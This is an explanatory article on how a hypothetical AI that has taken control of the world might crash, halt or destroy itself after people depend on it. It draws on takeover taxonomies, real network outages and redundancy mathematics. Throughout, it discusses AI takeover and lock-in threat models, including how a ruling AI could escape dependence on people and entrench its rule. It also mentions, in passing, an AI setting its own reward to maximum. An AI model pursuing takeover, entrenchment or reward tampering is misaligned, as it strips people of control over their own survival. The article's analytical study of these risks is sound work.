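# If an AI that ran the world stopped working: crashes, halts and self-destruction after humanity depends on it

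## What does it mean for a world-controlling AI to fail late?

A late-stage failure happens when an AI that has gained control of the world stops working after people have come to depend on it. Suppose one AI has run every country's power grids, farms and freight for forty years, and has done it so well that hardly anyone has learned how a substation works or stored seed. If the AI then stops, the grids go down, food is stranded in transit, and people have to repair equipment that no person designed.

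No such AI exists, and the few people who have written about the possibility argue from theory. Most work on AI catastrophe concerns lasting hostile control, in which a ruling AI keeps working for a long time and acts against human interests. Late failure is a different danger that requires no hostility, since an AI could govern well and then break.

### The terms

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a dictatorship could be a singleton, but this section considers an AI in that position.

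Bostrom's discussion suggests that a singleton's power to prevent threats is power over challengers, although read literally it would cover every internal threat to the singleton's existence and so seem to make a late failure impossible. He writes that a singleton might be perpetually stable, and the means he gives are surveillance, mind control and other security technologies, which work against challengers rather than faults such as a corrupted file. An AI could therefore be safe from every rival and still break down, unless the skill that defeats rivals also removes faults. Much of the dispute is about whether it would.

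Control by itself doesn't produce dependence either. Bostrom describes a machine singleton that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is almost undetectable in daily life. If it stopped, shops would still open the next morning.

A ruling AI could crash, halt or destroy itself. A crash is an unintended stop caused by a fault in software or hardware. A halt is a stop without a fault, as when the system finishes its task, loops without acting, or finds no reason to act. In self-destruction, the system's own actions end its operation, by choice or through conflict among its parts. The boundaries are not always clear. If a system learns to set its own reward signal to the maximum and then does nothing else, that counts as a halt because no component has broken, though its designers would surely call it a malfunction.

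### Early and late failure

If an AI killed everyone tomorrow, it would soon stop working too, for reasons set out by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Data centres need power from a grid that people run and repair. Their processors last about five to seven years, and replacements come from a supply chain that has only a few key firms at each step and relies heavily on engineers' know-how. To be sure of surviving alone, an AI would first have to practise running the grid and making chips, and people would detect that more easily than they would detect it lying.

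*Self-sufficient AI* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) places the threshold at a self-sufficient AI population, defined as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra explained in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the AI must be deployed to do the work, not just able to do it. An AI able to run a power station is not self-sufficient while people still do the maintenance.

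Nobody knows how far off this is. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra said it was more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are judgements, and they differ mostly because Cotra and Lee disagree about how fast robots will become dexterous, durable and cheap to repair.

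An early failure happens below this threshold, while the AI still depends on people. If it kills them or loses their cooperation, it gradually stops working. If it merely breaks, the people who maintain its power stations and chip plants are still there and know their work. A late failure happens once the AI no longer needs people but they would struggle without it. The number of years in power matters only because it gives this reversal of dependence time to happen.

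In a middle stage, people and the AI depend on each other. Lee thinks an AI could direct a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, although this would take tens of millions of people and he doubts they would put up with it. If such an AI stopped, its workers would keep their tools and some practical skill but lose the plan for what to do next. That would be close to a late failure, though milder than a stop after full automation.

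A careful AI might well get past the early danger of depending on people. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence could use human infrastructure, including existing robots and laboratories, to build its own until it needed nobody. This argument seems sound, but it leaves open how long the system would keep running afterwards.

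### Where the idea comes from

Alexey Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation, drew up a chart of AI failures and showed it at a meetup in Moscow in June 2015. His English post of it, *A Map* (2015), sorts failures that could end in human extinction by the level the AI has reached: before it starts to improve itself, during its rise, or after it has taken over the world. Turchin added that an AI could also halt at a late stage, for technical or "philosophical" reasons. Part of this idea came from a Russian-language blog, hitthelimit, whose author held that any sufficiently complex AI halts. Earlier fiction had described similar failures. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people who live underground die when the machine that sustains them fails. Turchin also cited Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which AIs cease all visible activity about ten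 years after they begin.

The 2015 post has little on why people would die if the AI stopped. Turchin allowed that a stop need not be an existential risk, meaning one that threatens extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, if the AI had correctly formulated goals and had secured them for the time after it stopped. A reader's comment under *A Map* explained how dependence could make it one: the halt of even a friendly AI could be an existential risk if that AI controlled all the robots.

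*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Roman Yampolskiy, 2015) took up Turchin's work within months. Yampolskiy's scheme crosses two periods, before and after deployment, with four sources of danger: deliberate action, mistakes, the environment, and changes the system makes to itself. It includes some faults that could make a world-ruling AI fail, such as flipped bits and conflicts between modules over sub-goals. But Yampolskiy was studying how an AI becomes dangerous, and the scheme has no separate category for a ruling AI that does harm by ceasing to act.

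*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) arranges several dozen scenarios in a grid. The rows give the AI's power, which roughly tracks time. The columns give the agency behind the catastrophe: human error, malice or risk-taking; the AI's own errors and bugs; a bad relationship between AI and people, as when the AI has the wrong goals; the interaction of many agents; or no agency at all.

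| Level of AI | Stages within it | An example from the grid | Agency behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Present systems; "robotic brains" that could run cars, drones or home robots | Accident in critical infrastructure | Human error |
| Young | Human-level AI; revolt against its makers; confinement; hiding | AI kills people to gain world domination | AI with the wrong goals |
| Mature | Singleton; galactic AI | "AI halting problem" | The AI's own errors and bugs |

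One axis, the AI's power, indicates how much time remains to prepare. The other, the agency behind a danger, indicates whom prevention should address: scientists, states, society or the AI itself. "AI halting" is in the singleton row, under the AI's own errors. By that logic, it leaves the most time to prepare but the fewest people able to use it, because the AI is in control once the danger is present. People would have to act before the takeover or persuade the ruling AI to act.

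Turchin and Denkenberger use "halting" more broadly than the definition above. Their term includes both crashes and halts, covering technical breakdowns, infinite loops, finished tasks and philosophical dead ends. This makes some sense, because an AI in an infinite loop looks the same from outside as one that has halted. But the difference would matter a lot to anyone trying to restart the system. A crashed AI may run again once it is repaired, but an AI that stopped because it found no reason to act may stop again for the same reason.

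The grid also splits a late failure between two columns. The cause belongs in one, but part of the effect belongs in the last, which covers catastrophes that happen because no AI exists to control other dangers. A singleton that stops leaves the world in that condition. This may be one reason the scenario has attracted so little separate study. Turchin and Denkenberger counted it among the underexplored risks, though they judged it improbable. Later surveys still cite the scheme. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarises its two dimensions, power and agency, alongside about a dozen other classifications.

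The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner approached the subject from growth theory. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), first released in March 2025 and revised in April 2026, lists five ways in which rule by a transformative AI (TAI), one that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, could go wrong. In the first four, the AI keeps running but does not care about people, pursues too narrow or too wide a version of what they want, or lets the side effects of growth pile up. In the fifth, "The TAI Stops Working", people would have to rebuild with their own labour, and whether the stop amounted to an existential threat would depend on the state of the world at that moment. A footnote excludes an AI that stops at the instant of takeover, before it has done any harm, because Growiec and Prettner count that as no takeover. This is much the same distinction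 between early and late failure as the one above.

In their scheme, the stop happens to an AI with bad goals, or with goals that nobody can correct any longer, and a well-aligned, correctable AI has an extinction risk of zero. This is open to question because it leaves out a ruling AI with excellent goals and a faulty component. Turchin and Denkenberger's version covers that case better because it includes ordinary bugs and hardware errors.

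### Three kinds of ruler

Bostrom noted that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Similarly, Bess (2020) writes in *Plan B for Strong AI* that a superintelligent machine could be malicious or actively benevolent, or, perhaps more likely, could ignore biological creatures altogether. These differences matter for a late failure because they determine who would be alive when the machine stopped and what they would lose.

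People would depend most on an AI ruler that looked after them. It would take over providing for them because that is its purpose, and each year it did this well would weaken the case for keeping alternatives that people can run themselves. Growiec and Prettner expect the AI to replace human-made capital with robo-factories and specialised computers that nobody could operate or maintain without it. Turchin and Denkenberger write that brain implants, clouds of tiny robots and protection against other AIs could also fail along with the ruler. Giving an AI good goals, which is the aim of most safety research, would therefore not remove this risk and might make a failure more harmful.

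A caring ruler could resist this tendency. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies and regions to reduce the risk of everything failing together. An AI that took the possibility of its own breakdown seriously could go further and maintain stockpiles of food, simple tools and districts that feed themselves. These measures would reduce output and comfort, and the people they protect might well ask the AI to put comfort first.

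If the ruling AI ignores people, they keep more of their own systems for supporting themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that moves its activity into space and leaves behind only a guardian to stop people from building a rival AI. Life on Earth goes on much as it does today. If both the ruler and the guardian stopped, people could build rival AIs again, and few would go hungry. But the ruler's indifference may become more harmful over time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy so devoted to AI activity that it no longer maintains the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive. People might then live on whatever the AI economy left them, such as a share of its electricity, and they would lose that too if the AI stopped.

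If a hostile AI ruler has already killed everyone, its later failure harms nobody. Growiec and Prettner use *M(t)* for the probability that humanity survives until time *t* after the takeover. For an AI that does not care about human survival at all, they set *M(t)* = 0 from the start, so the extinction is part of the takeover and a later breakdown changes nothing for people. The case is harder if a hostile ruler keeps people alive as labour or captives. Its failure would end the abuse but might also end the food supply, and which mattered more would depend on how quickly the captives could provide for themselves.

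### Two conditions

A late failure is a catastrophe only if people are alive and dependent on the AI when it stops, and the AI does not recover in time. Controlling the world does not guarantee that either condition holds. Little may be lost if people can do without the AI, or if it restarts within an hour.

"In time" here means roughly while people can still live on stored food, stored fuel and whatever they can produce without the AI. If the system comes back within that period, or people manage to replace what it did, the result is a disruption. Otherwise people start to die, and the dead may include those who could have repaired it. The same fault could be trivial if the world has a year of grain in store and fatal if food is delivered on the day it is eaten. Bostrom's remark that under a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket" also applies, though he had bad rulers in mind. He pointed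 out that a failing state today has neighbours that can intervene, take in emigrants or serve as a model for reform, whereas a singleton that stopped would have no neighbours to send engineers.

Even when both conditions hold, humanity may not go extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a severe disaster, after which enough people and capacity remain to restore a viable civilisation, from extinction and from irreversible collapse. Populations live far apart and in different circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented global disaster. Showing that power would fail everywhere is therefore not enough to show that nobody could ever restore it, which would require separate evidence about stores, skills and surviving machinery.

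## How could a software fault stop a system spread across the whole world?

A ruling AI would presumably run on machines on every continent, and losing one of them would hardly matter. A software fault could stop the whole system only if it was in a part that everything else depends on, was in every copy at once, or spread. Turchin and Denkenberger list technical faults that could crash a ruling AI, reasoning from how computers work in general. There is better evidence about faults that spread, because telephone companies, cloud providers and others have published accounts of how small faults stopped very large networks.

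### The faults

The smallest fault on the list is one corrupted bit. Computers store data as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the decay of a radioactive atom can flip one. Most flips do little harm. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a highly centralised AI with one critical computer, where a flip alters the description of the AI's goal. In common number formats one bit holds the sign, so a flip there could turn a reward of +1 into a penalty of −1. The AI would probably keep running with its aim reversed, which is closer to lasting hostile control than to a crash. A flip in the machine's startup code would be more likely to stop it. In either case, the AI would have to keep something vital in one place with no second copy to check it against, which seems strange for a very capable system.

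Bugs that the AI adds to itself are harder to dismiss. A self-improving AI may introduce new bugs with each version of its code, so the more often it rewrites itself, the more likely a serious one becomes. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but that is far from an AI redesigning itself with nobody checking.

Installing a new version is also risky. In the more radical form of self-improvement that Turchin and Denkenberger describe, the AI rewrites its source code, tests it, stops the running version and starts the new one. It may lose control of its surroundings during the restart. If the new version doesn't start, something still running has to detect the failure and restore the old one. An AI spread over many machines could avoid this interruption by updating a few at a time, but then old and new versions would have to work together for a while, and some bugs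 appear when parts that work well separately interact.

Other bugs could date from before the takeover. Turchin and Denkenberger describe "sleeping" bugs, which the first programmers created by accident and which appear only at a very late stage. These bugs could survive even if the system had since rewritten itself many times, because programmers tend to leave old code alone when it works, and an AI might do the same.

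Testing would not find every fault, because a large system has too many possible internal states to check. A system with 300 on/off settings has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a real system has far more settings than that. Programmers can sometimes prove that a piece of code behaves correctly in every state without trying each one, and a superintelligent AI could presumably do this for much more of its code than people can. But such a proof relies on a description of correct behaviour, and an error in that description could still let a fault through.

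Turchin and Denkenberger think the testing problem would either limit how far most self-improving AIs could grow or push them onto riskier paths, especially if they were competing with other AIs. A singleton has no competitors, so once in power it could spend ten years on an update.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each update carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that stops the whole system for good. The chance of surviving one update is 0.9999. The chance of surviving 10,000 of them is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one fatal fault is about 63%:

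1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

At one update a day, 10,000 updates take about 27 years. At one an hour, they take about fourteen months.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is made up for the example. Published outage reports cannot supply a real one, because they cover the updates that failed and not the far larger number that went well. The result also depends on strong assumptions, including that the risk stays constant. An AI might get better at checking its own work. If it halved the risk after every 1,000 updates, the total chance of a fatal fault would level off at about 18%.

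The calculation also assumes that the updates are independent. If one blind spot in the AI's methods caused most of its bad updates, the faults would cluster, and an AI without that blind spot might never have a fault. Finally, the calculation leaves out rollback, which means returning to the previous version. If the AI could undo 99 of every 100 updates that would otherwise be fatal, the chance of a fatal one in 10,000 updates would fall to about 1%.

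Anyone who expects a crash on these grounds has to believe that the risk per update never falls very far and that some faults also defeat rollback. The arithmetic can't settle either point, but the real outages provide some evidence about rollback.

### How one fault reaches every machine

In 1990 AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States relied on 114 large switches, the computers that routed calls. According to Burke's *All Circuits are Busy Now* (1995), AT&T had designed the network so that no single switch could bring it down. In mid-December 1989 the company loaded new software into all 114, meant to help them react faster when a neighbouring switch came back into service after a fault.

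*AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) relays the company's official account of what happened next. At about 2:30 p.m. on 15 January, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem. As was routine, it stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it repaired itself, and it sent messages telling the connected switches to hold their calls. It then began sending calls again, and the other switches registered New York as back in service when the first call arrived. If a second call arrived within a hundredth of a second, while a switch was still updating its records, the new software damaged some of that switch's data. The affected processor then shut down to reset itself. Its backup took over, received another pair of closely spaced calls, and shut down too.

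The fault then spread through the recovery process. AT&T's Larry Seese described a chain reaction in which each switch, after resetting, began sending calls again and put its neighbours into the same condition (quoted in Neumann, 1990, *Cause of AT&T network failure*). AT&T said that about half the calls on its network failed (Sims, 1990, *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*). Burke puts the total at over 50 million blocked calls in nine hours and traces the flaw to one misplaced line of code.

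AT&T's engineers first tried their standard procedures, which did not work. They then suspended signalling traffic on the backup links, so fewer messages reached the affected processors, and by 11:30 p.m. the network was stable. The next day they went back to the old program. The duplicate processors had not helped because they ran the same code, an example of common-cause failure.

In the outage of July 2024, CrowdStrike itself sent the fault to its customers' machines, so it did not have to spread from one machine to another. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, and often updates it with small data files describing new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a file format introduced in February had 21 fields, but the program reading it supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every file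 accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to check it. On 19 July a new file required a specific value there. The program tried to read the missing 21st value, read past the end of its list into other memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had several checks that might have caught this. The tests during development had also accepted any value in the 21st field. A separate program that validated new files approved this one because it too was written to expect 21 values. The company did not release such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, which would have limited the damage even after the other checks failed.

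About 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Many kept restarting and crashing again because CrowdStrike's software loads early during startup. Customers and partners brought many systems back within hours, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of installations of the affected type were online.

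A ruling AI could avoid this mistake by sending each update to a few machines first and waiting. That works well when a fault appears quickly, but AT&T's faulty software ran for a month, including the busy Christmas season, before it caused any trouble.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

AT&T's network also stayed unstable long after the New York switch had recovered, because ordinary traffic kept setting off the fault. Engineers now call this wider class of problems metastable failures, in which something keeps the system overloaded after the original trigger has gone. That trigger can be a bug or a brief surge in demand.

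*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Some requests go unanswered, and the programs that sent them try again, so the load rises to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep going unanswered and the programs keep retrying. The service stays overloaded, although it could handle the original 700 requests a second without the retries.

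Even after the original problem is fixed, waiting does not clear the backlog. While the programs send every request twice, the service cannot catch up until real demand falls below 500 a second. Engineers therefore usually turn some users away until the backlog clears, which they call load shedding. If demand had been 450 a second from the start, the doubled requests would have stayed within the restored capacity, and the service would have recovered without help.

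Operators run systems this close to failure because it is cheaper. In another example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. The operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests, so the service can now take 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. Operators routinely accept this risk, and in a complicated system they can only guess how large it is.

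Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, added a case from inside Twitter, and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They relied on judgement to identify some of them because the reports often left out details. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports, and engineers shed load directly in over 55% of cases. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

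This finding weakens the hope that perfect code would be enough to keep a ruling AI running, because the whole system can seize up even when every component does exactly what its designer intended. Testing also faces the problem of too many states again. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues write in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that testing for these failures is infeasible unless engineers first narrow down a vast range of possible conditions. A superintelligent AI might be much better at narrowing them down. It could also keep a lot of idle capacity, since it would have no shareholders to object to unused machines.

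### Why a restart can fail

Suppose a login service keeps its records in a database, the database runs on machines that a scheduling program assigns, and the scheduling program needs the login service to confirm who is giving it commands. While all of them are running, nobody notices the circle. After a complete stop, none can start, because each needs another to be running first. Someone has to break the circle from outside, for example by giving the scheduler a temporary way to work without logins.

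The AWS outage of October 2025 is a partial example. AWS rents out computing power, and many of its own services use a database called DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a fault in the automatic system that maintains the database's entry in the internet's address directory. One program wrote plans for the directory, and three independent copies of a second program, running in separate locations, applied them.

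On the night of 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy was deleting out-of-date plans at that moment, and it deleted the old plan even though that plan was now in use. This emptied the directory entry for the whole Northern Virginia region, so programs that needed the database could no longer find it. The deletion also left all three copies unable to apply a new plan, and people had to repair the system by hand. The fault came from the way two of the three copies interacted, although AWS had built them for reliability.

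The engineers found the cause within an hour, but they had to apply temporary fixes to get some of their internal tools working before they could go further. The directory was correct again at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began, but the outage went on for almost twelve more hours.

During the failure, a program that manages AWS's physical servers could not complete its regular checks on them because the checks used the database. When the database came back, the program tried to re-establish contact with a very large number of servers. The attempts took so long that they expired before finishing, and each expired attempt added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely fits the definition of a metastable failure.

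The engineers had no established procedure for recovering from this. They tried several things, and at 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, which cleared the queues. A backlog of network settings then left new servers without working connections. Automatic health checks failed on these servers and took capacity out of service, including some that was healthy, until the engineers turned off part of the automation. Most services were normal by 2:20 p.m. on 20 October, but some data-warehouse customers had to wait until early the next morning.

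Much of the damage after 2:25 a.m. therefore came from automatic systems all trying to recover at once. A singleton restarting after a worldwide stop would have to bring back far more services than in this case, and it might never have practised doing so. It could rehearse on a copy of part of itself, but rehearsing the whole restart would mean temporarily shutting down services worldwide.

### The outages of November 2026

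In the week to 17 November 2026, failures hit several large organisations. AI researcher Rohit Krishnan's analysis found that this was probably the worst run of technology outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026). The organisations gave separate explanations.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Official explanation |
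|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email and other Microsoft 365 services | Dormant defect, extra traffic and reduced capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic network; departures stopped nationwide | Bad router installation that overloaded older equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments, which arrived late | Software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and support services | Internal update |
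| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal classified network | Maintenance, involving a security patch |

Microsoft's failure combined most of the mechanisms above. In July, the company introduced the defect in a fix for the gateway servers that connect users to its services. It released the fix gradually around the world over several weeks, with no sign of trouble. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that later exposed the defect: some servers were out of service for maintenance, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateway, and North American use was at its daily peak. Without the defect, the gateway would have handled all three conditions.

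As servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then failed too. More than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive within two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A safeguard that should have kept the failure from spreading around the world also failed. Servers that came back received a large backlog of traffic and failed again.

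Microsoft's normal tools could not quickly reverse a change that was months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The disruption lasted nearly 24 hours. The outage is the best evidence here that a dormant fault can make rollback slow, though not impossible, even with a staged release.

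The FAA's failure began at a radio communications site in Arkansas, where a technician was installing a router. Excess traffic reached older equipment at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres became unstable, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). The FAA's head blamed a bad installation. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). L3Harris blocked traffic from the Arkansas site and another in Texas, and flights resumed after nearly five hours, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Some radio and radar kept working throughout,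 and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

Officials and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage. AI is indirectly connected, however, because AI tools are finding security flaws much faster than before, and organisations are hurrying to install fixes before attackers can use the flaws. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, could not come back up after being patched in response to an alert about PHP, a language behind many websites.

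Patching has increased. Microsoft's November security release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Its author, who works with technology executives, believes that pressure on overstretched staff contributed to some of the outages but cannot say which. Among the cases in the table, only the NSA's has an official explanation that points to hurried patching.

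A singleton probably would not face this pressure to patch quickly. Organisations rush patches because attackers may exploit a flaw within days, but a secure singleton has no serious attackers. Even if it found a thousand flaws in itself in one month, it could fix them slowly and test each fix, unless it feared attacks from its own parts or the people it ruled.

### Who did the repairs

All of these systems recovered, and each was repaired by people outside the failed system. AT&T's engineers could still get food without long-distance service. CrowdStrike's customers could work on crashed computers in person, and AWS engineers could turn off automation that was making things worse. The failures were also limited in reach. AWS servers that were already running kept running, and more than 99% of the world's Windows machines never crashed in July 2024. None of these cases shows that a large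 network can fail everywhere and stay down.

After a singleton crashed, there might be nobody in the position of those engineers, and the tools for repairing it might have stopped too. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that a superhuman AI would design a way to recover from most bugs, such as a "safe mode", a reduced version that keeps running while the rest is down. A simple program with a list of instructions would be enough for a fault that the AI had foreseen. But the AWS engineers had no instructions for the collapse they faced and had to find a fix by trial and error. A safe mode that could do the same would have to be a capable AI itself, and the more code it shared with the main system, the more likely it would be to crash from the same fault.

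## Would spare copies and error correction prevent a total failure?

A ruling AI with no outside engineers would have to keep its own spare copies. It could store thousands of copies of its software and data on different continents, compare them constantly, and replace any that went wrong. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the best case that this would work. Lock-in is a state in which a feature of the world, such as who rules it, is very likely to persist for a very long time.

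### The case for near-permanent rule

Finnveden and colleagues describe a "dominant institution" that relies on AI systems for all its essential work and that nobody can challenge militarily or economically. They think it could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years.

Error correction would repair small faults in the AI's memory and calculations. Fires and earthquakes strike one place at a time, so the institution could replace a lost copy from copies elsewhere. Only a worldwide event could destroy every copy, and natural events of that size are rare. An asteroid or supervolcano does most of its global damage by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for years, and an AI could get through that on nuclear power or stored energy.

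The institution would also need its AI systems to keep the same goals while they learned. It could often reset them to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. If a job required long experience, less experienced systems could supervise the one doing it. For a major decision, the institution could start many copies of the original system, give each a slightly different account of the evidence, and take a majority vote. If some argument or discovery still unsettled the copies, the institution could shield them from it, even if that meant stopping progress in philosophy or technology.

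Finnveden and colleagues conclude that, with all this in place, only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could end the institution. They are most doubtful about defending it against cyberattack, because a hack might do worldwide harm where power is very centralised.

They claim that such stability is feasible but say little about whether it is likely. They call the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure that goals would stay fixed, since an AI that keeps learning might change its aims even if every computer worked perfectly. They also assume that people have learned to build AI that reliably pursues the intended goals, and leave aside whether an AI that had seized power could be equally stable. Such an AI could use the same methods, although it might have had less time to test itself.

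### How voting removes errors

Suppose a copy answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 1% of the time. Three copies answer the same question, and the system accepts the answer that at least two of them give. The vote goes wrong only if two or three copies are wrong at once. If *p* is the chance that one copy is wrong, and the copies err independently, the chance of a wrong vote is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

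If each copy independently gives a wrong answer with probability *p* = 0.01, a majority vote of three copies is wrong with probability about 0.0003, or 1 in 3,400. With five copies the chance is about 1 in 100,000, and with seven about 1 in 3 million. For any odd number of copies *n*, it is at most [4*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*n*/2), or about 0.2^*n* when *p* is 1%, so it falls exponentially as copies are added. Voting helps only if *p* is below one half, and makes the answers worse if *p* is above it.

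The system also has to keep correcting itself. In *Probabilistic Logics*, von Neumann (1952) considered a memory cell that may wrongly flip at every step. If the chance of a flip is 1 in 1,000, then after 1,000 steps the cell is right only about 57% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Frequently comparing the cell with other copies stops the errors from building up.

The part that counts the votes may fail too. If it gives the wrong result with probability *ε*, and each of the three copies is wrong with probability *η*, the error after the vote is

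*η** = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

When *ε* is below 1/6, repeated rounds of voting settle at an error rate slightly above *ε*. When it is 1/6 or more, the error rate moves towards one half, which makes the answers random. Even below 1/6, the system can't be more reliable than the last part in the chain. Von Neumann avoided this limit by sending each message along a bundle of many lines, so that there was no single last part. The message counts as "yes" if nearly all the lines carry a signal, so a few broken parts cannot change it.

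A long calculation needs more copies than a short one, but not many more. Suppose it has *w* steps and the whole calculation may fail with a probability of at most *δ*. It is enough for each step to fail with a probability of at most *δ*/*w*, because *w* such chances add up to no more than *δ*. If *m* copies reduce the error per step to *c*^*m*, for some *c* below 1, then

*m* = log(*w*/*δ*) / log(1/*c*)

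The total work is *w* times *m*, so for a fixed *δ* it grows roughly as *w* log *w*. If each copy errs 1% of the time, the vote counter never fails, and a 1% chance of failure is acceptable for the whole calculation, then a million steps require 11 copies of each step and a trillion steps require 19.

Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that for almost all functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, unreliable parts raise the number of parts needed by only a constant factor. A logarithmic increase is unavoidable for a few very sensitive functions, as Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* after finding doubtful steps in an earlier proof. One such function is parity, which tests whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, so a single wrong bit reverses the answer.

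An AI that could take over the world would surely have the resources to run nineteen copies of an important calculation, so random hardware faults are unlikely to stop it.

### When the copies fail together

All of these results depend on errors being independent. Von Neumann wrote that it would be more realistic to let malfunctions depend on one another, but he assumed independence because it was simpler. Finnveden and colleagues accept that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for a meteor that hits a whole computer. They propose keeping the copies far apart, which protects against meteors but not against bugs, because every copy has the same bugs wherever it is. Error correction helps to preserve those bugs by keeping every copy exact.

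Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables many copies because they share a design, an input or a supplier. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause, such as a design error, from the coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes all the copies to it. Coupling factors include location, maintenance staff, procedures and software. Moving a copy to another continent removes the shared location but may leave the other factors in place.

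The most widely used way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides the failures of each unit into independent ones and shared ones, and the fraction that is shared is *β*. A shared failure takes out every unit at once. Suppose that a unit fails in a given period with probability *p*, and that one surviving unit is enough to keep the system going. The chance that all *n* units fail is then approximately

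*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]^*n*

If three units each have a 1% chance of failing, and 5% of failures are shared by all three, the chance that all three fail together is about 0.0005. Shared failures contribute 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and independent failures add 0.0095 cubed, which is less than 0.000001. The total is around 500 times what it would be if the units were fully independent.

| Units | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with 5% shared |
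|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000501 |
| 5 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0005 |

Adding copies beyond the third brings almost no benefit. Cutting the fraction of failures shared by all copies from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the chance of total failure about tenfold, which a million extra copies could not do.

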